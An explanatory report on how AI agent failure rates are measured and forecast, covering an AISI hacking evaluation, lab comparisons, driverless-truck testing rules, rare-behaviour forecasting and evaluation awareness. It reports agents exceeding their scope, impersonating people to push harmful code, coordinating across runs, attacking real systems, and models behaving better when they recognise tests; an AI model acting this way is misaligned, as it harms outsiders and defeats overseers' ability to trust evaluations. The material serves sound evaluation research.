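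The evaluation consisted of 122 runs of a hacking challenge, using seven models and two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people or organisations. In the worst, an agent tried to slip harmful code into publicly used software by posing as several people to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused. AISI found no evidence of harm outside the test.

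Agents overstepped their task in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8%, with a 95% interval from 4.5% to 14.4%. They took 19 such actions in total, or about 16 per 100 runs. The rate per run treats a run with one improper message the same as one with a long campaign of deception. The rate per action reflects persistence, but it depends on how investigators divide up what an agent did. If an agent creates three fake accounts to deceive the same person, one investigator might record three actions and another might record one. AISI says most of the 19 actions belonged to one sustained effort by a single agent.

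The results also varied between models. AISI gives the number of runs for two of them. Only one of the ten runs with unsanctioned actions was a GPT-5.6 Sol run, so the other nine must have been Mythos 5 runs.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share of runs | 95% interval | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 11–35% | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 0.5–14.5% | 2 |
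| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0–8% | 0 |
| All models | 122 | 10 | 8% | 4.5–14.4% | 19 |

The overall 8% is an average across seven models, weighted by how many times AISI ran each one. With equal weights, the average would be 3.4%, and neither average describes any particular model.

The intervals assume that the runs were independent, which wasn't entirely true. One agent left public messages offering to cooperate with others working on the challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts and instructions it had left. One run could therefore make misbehaviour in later runs more likely, so the real uncertainty is greater than the intervals show.

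The instructions also differed between runs. In some, a mistake led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the challenge without going beyond its intended scope. AISI thinks that near-impossible tasks push models towards improper methods, but some agents went beyond their scope even when the instructions allowed a legitimate solution. Separate rates for the correct and faulty instructions would show how much the mistake contributed.

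Neither the 8% nor the 16 actions per 100 runs measures how often agents act improperly in deployment. The public gets these models with classifiers on, and most people don't ask them to hack into a network. If we applied the 8% to a million ordinary coding tasks, we would predict improper actions towards outsiders in about 80,000 of them, but the test gives no reason to expect that. Reweighting the results can't fix this, because none of the 122 runs was an ordinary task with the classifiers on.

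Even two tests of the same model without safeguards can give very different rates. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI tested whether models facing difficult or impossible tasks would exceed their authorised scope. Without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time, compared with one run in 35 at AISI. Both results can be correct because the tasks and the definitions of failure differed. OpenAI reports 0% for GPT-6 Astra on the same test. Under the zero-event rule, zero failures in 100 attempts would still be consistent with a true rate of up to 3% on those tasks, and the rate on other tasks could be higher.

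AISI plans tighter network controls, checks that tasks have a legitimate solution, and monitoring that can block improper actions as they happen. These changes are sensible, but they will make later results hard to compare with the 122 runs. If a monitor stops every attempt and AISI counts only actions that reach the outside world, the rate will fall to zero even if the models behave as before. AISI would need to count blocked attempts separately.

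Blocking all internet access would prevent most such incidents, but Irregular argues that it would make tests less realistic, because human attackers use the internet too. For many tests, an evaluator could instead allow only a short list of addresses. The agents at AISI had internet access so that they could download tools, and a list of approved download sites might have been enough.

### What two laboratories would have to publish

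Suppose one laboratory reports that its agent exceeded its authorised scope in 2% of test runs, and another reports 6%. The first agent could be safer, or the second laboratory could have set harder tasks or switched off more safeguards. Tests of prompt injection already have this problem. *Study Finds Four Major AI Labs Use Incompatible Prompt Injection Metrics* summarises a June 2026 comparison by VentureBeat, which found that no two of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta measured the same thing. Anthropic reported that attackers hijacked its browser agent in 31% of test scenarios before safeguards engaged. Comparing that figure with another developer's result after safeguards would penalise Anthropic for publishing the more demanding measurement.

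For a fair comparison, the laboratories would have to keep the following conditions the same and publish the details.

| Part | Keep the same | Publish |
|---|---|---|
| Model | One fixed version of each model throughout the test | Version, date and settings |
| Task set | Tasks and number of attempts at each | Types of task, difficulty, and any that turned out to be impossible |
| Harness | Tools, memory and instructions, or each developer's own harness in a separate comparison | The software, or a full description |
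| Budget | Limits on time, money and reasoning effort | Scores at several limits, and how many runs reached them |
| Scorer | Definition of failure and treatment of cheating | Results under each treatment, and error rates from human checks |
| Safeguards | On or off | Both results, where testing without safeguards is safe |
| Network boundary | What the agent can reach and what the instructions tell it | Result of a check before the test, and any breach |
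| Counts | Rules for separating runs and actions | Total runs, affected runs, actions and blocked attempts |
| Test provider | No need to match | Who built and ran the environment |

OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 shows how performance changes with reasoning effort instead of giving a single score. OpenAI also warns that the card's figures for older models come from recent versions of those models and may differ slightly from the figures in earlier cards. A reader who takes each model's score from a different document may therefore be comparing versions that OpenAI never tested side by side.

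Naming the test provider would help readers recognise a shared fault. If the four developers had named Irregular in their published test results, a customer who read about Anthropic's incidents in July could have asked the other three whether they had used the same environment.

Some details can't be public. Developers could train their models on published tasks, which would raise the scores without making the models more reliable, and a description of a security test might help an attacker. An independent evaluator could keep the tasks secret and confirm that both laboratories used them under the same conditions.

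Laboratories also need to keep their records long enough to check results later. For security incidents involving agents, *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) recommends recording the agent's tools, permissions and memory, along with a trace of what it did. The paper warns that the EU AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs may be too short for problems discovered late. Anthropic found its January incident in August, so a laboratory that deleted its test logs after six months could have missed it.

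As a check, both laboratories could run the same third model as a reference. Suppose it exceeds its scope in 4% of runs at the first laboratory and 12% at the second, the same threefold difference as between the original results of 2% and 6%. Each laboratory's own agent would then fail half as often as the reference model, so the results would give no evidence that one agent is safer than the other. But the ARC-AGI-3 results show that a harness can affect scores much more at one setting than at another, so dividing by the reference model's rate isn't a reliable correction. If the reference results differ that much, the laboratories should test both agents again in the same environment.

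## When test results predict failures in use

Two laboratories that run identical tests can learn which agent fails less often in those tests. But their customers want to know how often an agent will fail at their own work. A failure rate measured in one testing regime predicts the rate in another, or in ordinary use, only if six conditions hold.

| Condition | Example of a breach | Can calculation correct it? |
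|---|---|---|
| Same failure event | The test counts attempts, but the incident log counts harm | Yes, if someone can recount both sets of records under one definition |
| Same system and safeguards | The test ran without the filter that customers get | Partly, if someone has measured what the filter stops on similar tasks |
| Comparable supervision | A safety driver was on board during the test | Rarely, because nobody sees what would have happened without the driver |
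| Known mix of conditions | Half the test tasks were difficult, compared with a tenth in use | Yes, by reweighting, for conditions that the test included |
| Equal chance of detection | A scorer checks every test run, but users notice only some errors | Yes, if someone has measured both detection rates |
| Behaviour unaffected by being tested | The model recognises the test and behaves better | No |

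Correcting for missed failures or for a different mix of tasks takes simple arithmetic. Correcting for supervision is harder, because replaying a supervisor's takeover in a simulator only partly recovers what would have happened without the takeover. Test data alone can't show how a model behaves when it doesn't treat its situation as a test.

### Truck miles from other states

In 2026, California had to decide how much weight to give test results from elsewhere. Until April of that year, the state barred automated vehicles of more than about 10,000 pounds, so companies had to test self-driving trucks in states such as Texas and Arizona. Those states already had rules for such trucks (Cannon, 2026, *California sets rules for driverless trucking*).

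Under the California DMV rules, a company must log 500,000 autonomous miles with a safety driver before it may test heavy trucks without one. At least 100,000 of those miles must be driven in California, within the operational design domain planned for the driverless trucks, and the rest may be driven in other jurisdictions. Commercial deployment requires another 500,000 miles without a driver, again with at least 100,000 in the state. Inside Global Tech puts the total at a million miles, including 200,000 in California. Cars need only 50,000 miles at each stage, but miles driven outside California don't count.

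To claim the credit, a company must give the state its out-of-state mileage, system failures, federal crash reports and hard-braking events for the previous year. California's definitions therefore apply to both sets of miles. The out-of-state operating domain must also be the same as the planned one or comparable to it. The California DMV considers two domains the same if their road types, lanes, speeds, environment and traffic are identical. It considers them comparable if they are similar enough in key respects to show that the truck can operate safely in California. The department sets no numerical limits for comparability and judges the evidence the company submits.

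Driverless trucks have no test driver, so they generate no system-failure reports. Immobilization reports cover them inside California, but the state DMV's list of required records for out-of-state miles omits those reports. A driverless truck that blocked a motorway lane in Texas would not have to appear in the summary unless it had also crashed or braked hard.

The 100,000 local miles allow the DMV to check whether the domains are comparable, but only for fairly common events. Suppose a company's trucks had four serious failures in 400,000 miles in Texas, or one per 100,000. If California's roads tripled that rate, the local test would produce about three. But even if the rate stayed the same, there would be about an 8% chance of three or more failures, so the company couldn't be sure the rate had changed. If the trucks braked hard 200 times over the same Texas miles, a 50% higher rate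 in California would produce about 75 events in the local test instead of 50, a difference unlikely to be due to chance.

### From test drives to crash rates

Simulation results, like hard braking, are a useful guide only if they predict crashes. The California DMV accepts simulated data as support for an updated safety case when a company wants to change its deployment, but simulated miles don't count towards the required mileage.

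*Disengagement Analysis and Field Tests of a Prototypical Open-Source Level 4 Autonomous Driving System* (Seegert, Oefinger and colleagues, 2026) compares a road test with a simulated crash rate. Seegert and colleagues drove a van with open-source driving software for 236 km (147 miles) on a suburban route near Munich. The safety driver or a remote operator intervened 30 times, about once every five miles. An earlier study of the same family of software had used simulations to estimate a crash about once every 330 miles. Seegert and colleagues cite the difference as evidence of a gap between simulation and reality, but interventions and crashes are different events. They attribute six of the 30 interventions to over-cautious safety drivers, and in another five a remote operator helped the van when it was stuck.

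The van's more serious events allow a better comparison with the simulation. At the simulated crash rate, the van would average 0.44 crashes in 147 miles. Twice, the software lost its connection to the van while steering, and the van nearly hit the edge of the road. If both events would have ended in crashes without the driver, the true rate is probably higher than the simulated one, though two or more crashes would occur by chance about 7% of the time at the simulated rate. A traffic simulation can easily leave out this kind of connection failure.

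Disengagement rates would need the same kind of validation as hard braking. Waymo reported few disengagements in 2018, and its driverless cars later crashed much less often than human drivers. This is consistent with a link between disengagement rates and crash rates, but one company's record isn't enough to establish it.

Crash rates from testing with a safety driver can also be a poor guide to crash rates without one. In the 2024 comparison of Waymo and Cruise in San Francisco, cars with a safety driver crashed about as often as human drivers, whereas Waymo's driverless cars now have 90% fewer injury crashes than human drivers there. A prediction based on the safety-driver rate would have been far too high, although the two figures cover different software, years and kinds of crash. For a system that depends heavily on its safety drivers, such a prediction would be too low.

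### Forecasting failures too rare to test

For general AI systems, the difference in scale between test and use is much larger. An evaluation may contain a few thousand queries, while the most popular models answer billions a day. A behaviour that occurs once in a million answers will probably not appear in the test, but it will occur thousands of times a day in use.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates such risks from tests in which the behaviour may never have occurred. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same query, sent 1,000 times, can produce 999 refusals and one dangerous answer. A query's elicitation probability, p, is the probability that it produces the behaviour. It is more informative than a single answer because it distinguishes a query that had a good chance of producing the behaviour but didn't from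 one that had no chance.

The method has four steps:

1. Estimate p for every test query, either by sampling many answers or by calculating how likely the model is to produce a particular harmful text.
2. Convert each p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit the straight line log S(ψ) = aψ + b. Here S(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ, and a is negative because fewer queries reach higher scores.
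4. Extend the line to the number of queries expected in use, n. The worst of n queries should be roughly the one-in-n query, for which S = 1/n. Its score is ψₙ = −(log n + b)/a, and its elicitation probability is pₙ = e^(−e^(−ψₙ)).

For example, suppose the one-in-100 query has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁴ and the one-in-1,000 query has 10⁻³. The exponent shrinks by a quarter, from 4 to 3. On a straight line, it shrinks by another quarter with every tenfold increase in queries, to 2.25 for the one-in-10,000 query and 1.69 for the one-in-100,000 query. The worst of 100,000 queries would then produce the behaviour about 2% of the time, 20 times as often as the worst query in a test of 1,000.

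A developer may also want the probability of at least one failure when the model answers each query once:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

This can be high even if no single query is dangerous. With a million queries that each have a one-in-a-million chance, it is 63%.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 test queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. Some very large misses must have raised that average, since 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. A simpler method, which fits a log-normal distribution to all the test queries, was off by a factor of about 250. It also gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the main method, and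 low forecasts give false reassurance. The main method's forecasts of the probability of at least one failure, made from 1,000 queries, were off by a factor of about 20.

Those tests mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful text, which takes little compute. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled whole answers and counted those that contained key information. This count is closer to what a developer needs to know, but it takes hundreds of samples per query. The average error in that experiment was only a factor of about 1.5.

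The method assumes that queries in the test and in use come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues didn't test what happens when the distributions differ, and they didn't check any forecast against a real deployment. Their simulated attackers didn't adapt to the model's answers, though real ones would. The line depends on only ten queries, and the highest scores in a small test may not yet follow the shape the theory predicts for the extreme tail. The largest extrapolation they checked was about a thousandfold, but going from 1,000 test queries to a billion in use is a millionfold.

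### Tests built from real conversations

A developer with a deployed model can get realistic queries from its own records. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, did this at OpenAI. They took ChatGPT conversations with identifying information removed, cut each off after a user's message, and had a new model write the next answer. Another model graded the answers for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After the release, the same grader checked a sample of the new model's real answers.

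This design keeps the failure events and the detection method the same and brings the mix of conversations close to that of real use. Random sampling also avoids part of the problem Khlaaf raised, because nobody has to list a general model's applications first.

For GPT-5.4, the researchers registered their first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. They then made the simulation more realistic and froze new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before they looked at the outcomes. The table gives six of the 20 results, in cases per 100,000 answers.

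| Behaviour | Previous model in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Observed for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing the results of tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Stating as fact what its own reasoning treats as untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
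| Using the browser as a calculator while pretending to search | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast for tools was impressive because the rate had more than tripled, but the observed rate of pretended searches was 21 times the forecast. Five of the 20 forecasts were wrong by more than a factor of two, and all five were too low, which is the worse direction of error for someone deciding whether to release a model.

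Repeating the previous model's rates would have given slightly better forecasts overall, and the forecasts made before the release didn't beat that baseline either. But the simulation was closer than the baseline for eight of the 11 behaviours whose rates had changed by a factor of 1.5 or more. Developers mainly want to know about such changes, so the method is still useful, but the evidence doesn't support treating its numbers as precise.

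Williams and colleagues also compared the simulation with OpenAI's conventional test, which uses prompts that made earlier models misbehave. GPT-5.4 produced hateful content in 5.7% of those tests, almost 150 times its rate in real use. Its test rate was 0.0% for extremist content and for help with non-violent crimes, yet both occurred in real use, so no single correction factor could convert test rates into real ones. Across three releases, the conventional test correctly predicted whether a behaviour would become more or less common for seven of 13 substantial changes, compared with 12 for the simulation.

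The researchers looked for the source of the errors by having GPT-5.4 answer again in conversations from its own deployment. This gave the test the right mix of conversations, so any remaining difference had to come from the simulation. That difference explained most of the largest errors, and without it the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect that their software generated answers somewhat differently from the live product, and they say they have since fixed this.

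Agents are harder to simulate because their answers depend on files, websites and other programs that may have changed. Williams and colleagues had another model imitate the tools, with access to the original code and to records of earlier tool responses. When a model was then given a real record and a simulated one, it did no better than chance at picking the real one. This suggests that the simulation is realistic, but it doesn't show that forecasts based on it are accurate. The researchers give forecasts for GPT-5.5 as a coding agent inside OpenAI, but no observed rates to compare them with.

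Outsiders can't obtain OpenAI's conversations, but they can make forecasts from public ones. Forecasts based on WildChat, a collection from 2023 and 2024, were off by an average factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent private data. That is surprisingly good for such old conversations, though the result applies only to chat. The OpenAI data also exclude business customers, the company's coding agent and conversations with attached files, so even forecasts based on private data don't cover all use.

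Neither source helps much with very rare failures. A disaster that happens once in 10 million conversations will probably not appear in a simulation of one million. Jones and colleagues' method could extend predictions to rarer failures if developers applied it to realistic conversations, but someone would have to check those predictions against real deployments.

### Models that recognise a test

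Replaying conversations also makes a test harder for a model to recognise. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) measures it in two ways. Unprompted awareness means the model mentions a test in its reasoning or answer without being asked. Prompted awareness is its ability to distinguish tests from real use when asked. Williams and colleagues measured both in GPT-5.2, along with "metagaming", or reasoning about how others will check or score the work.

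| Measure | Real conversations | Conventional tests |
|---|---|---|
| A separate copy of the model classifies the record as a test | 5.38% | 98.9–100% |
| The model's reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 1.2–26.8% of alignment tests |
| The model's reasoning shows metagaming | 0.12% | 0.84–76% |

On all three measures, results from replayed conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of those from real use. The conventional tests often contained obvious signs that they were tests, such as exam-style questions or a request to write a file called solution.py.

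Awareness of being tested can also change during training. In an experimental OpenAI training run in 2025, it reportedly rose from 2% to 20.6%. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of the tests it doesn't recognise and 2% of those it does. The same rise would lower its measured failure rate from 9.8% to 8.4%, an apparent improvement of about 15%, even though its behaviour in each situation stayed the same. If it recognised 76% of tests, its measured rate would be 3.9%.

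Several experiments suggest that tests miss some misbehaviour because models are aware of being tested. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) summarises work by OpenAI with the evaluator Apollo Research, and separate work by Anthropic. In both, models misbehaved more when researchers suppressed this awareness. Anthropic's model had shown almost no misaligned behaviour in the ordinary tests.

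But believing that it is being tested can also make a model behave worse. Anthropic's Mythos 5 attacked real systems after concluding that it was still in a simulation, and it might have stopped if it had understood that they were real. An analyst therefore can't assume that a score is too low just because the model recognised the test.

Discarding runs in which a model mentions being tested doesn't solve the problem, because the model may recognise other tests without saying so, and the tests it finds suspicious may also be the most demanding. Evaluators can learn something by suppressing this awareness inside the model, but they are then testing an altered system. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that one outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being in a test too often for the results to be reliable. Declining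 was better than publishing a reassuring result that nobody could interpret.

More realistic tests reduce models' awareness of being tested but may not eliminate it. AISI notes in its case study that people probably don't yet give models the most dangerous tasks, so a model has good reason to suspect a test whenever it sees one. Replayed conversations have another weakness, because the earlier answers come from a different model. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) studies whether models notice that they didn't write the history attributed to them. A model that notices may treat the conversation as artificial even though a real user started it.

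### From a test score to a million tasks

Suppose a company wants a coding agent to do a million tasks a year. An evaluator has run the agent on 10,000 test tasks, with no monitor to stop it, and it tried to exceed its permissions in 100 of them. Applying that 1% rate directly would predict 10,000 failures per million tasks.

The agent overstepped in 90 of the 5,000 difficult test tasks (1.8%) and 10 of the 5,000 simple ones (0.2%). Only about 10% of the company's own tasks are difficult, so the expected rate there is 0.1 × 1.8% + 0.9 × 0.2% = 0.36%, or 3,600 attempts per million tasks. The company also uses a monitor that blocks about 90% of such attempts, which leaves about 360 failures per million tasks.

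The next table varies one assumption at a time and keeps the others fixed.

| Assumption | Range | Failures per million tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Chance variation in the test results | 95% interval | 240–480 |
| Share of difficult tasks in the company's work | 5–20% | 280–520 |
| Share of attempts that the monitor blocks | 95–80% | 180–720 |
| Share of tests that the agent recognised, if it behaves perfectly in those | 0–98.9% | 360–33,000 |

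Evaluation awareness widens the range far more than anything else. If the agent never oversteps in a test it recognises, all the failures come from the tests it doesn't recognise, and the estimate has to be divided by the share of tests in that group. The result depends on how awareness is measured. If it is measured by explicit mentions of a test, the highest rate that Williams and colleagues found for GPT-5.2 (26.8%) would raise the estimate to about 490. If it is measured by metagaming, the highest rate (76%) would raise it to 1,500. If the agent recognises every test that a separate copy can identify, even the lowest detection rate (98.9%) would raise it to 33,000.

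The test results don't rule out the last figure, 1,500. It is hard to believe, because the agent would have to attempt something forbidden in a third of its real tasks, and the company would soon notice. Running another 10,000 test tasks would narrow the range in the first row of the table but not in the last.

A trial in real use would be more informative. The company could give the agent 5,000 of its ordinary tasks and log every attempt, including those the monitor blocks. If it logged 18 attempts, the attempt rate would be 0.36%, with a 95% interval of 0.21% to 0.57%. With the monitor blocking 90% of attempts, that would mean 210 to 570 failures per million tasks. The trial would also have the right mix of tasks, although the agent might behave differently if it could tell from its instructions that it was being tested. About two of the 18 attempts would probably get past the monitor,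 so the company should begin with tasks whose effects it can reverse.

The company would also have to look for failures as carefully after the trial as during it. If 360 failures occur in the full million tasks and staff notice only 30% of them, the incident log will contain about 110. The company might then conclude that the forecast was three times too high, even though it was correct.
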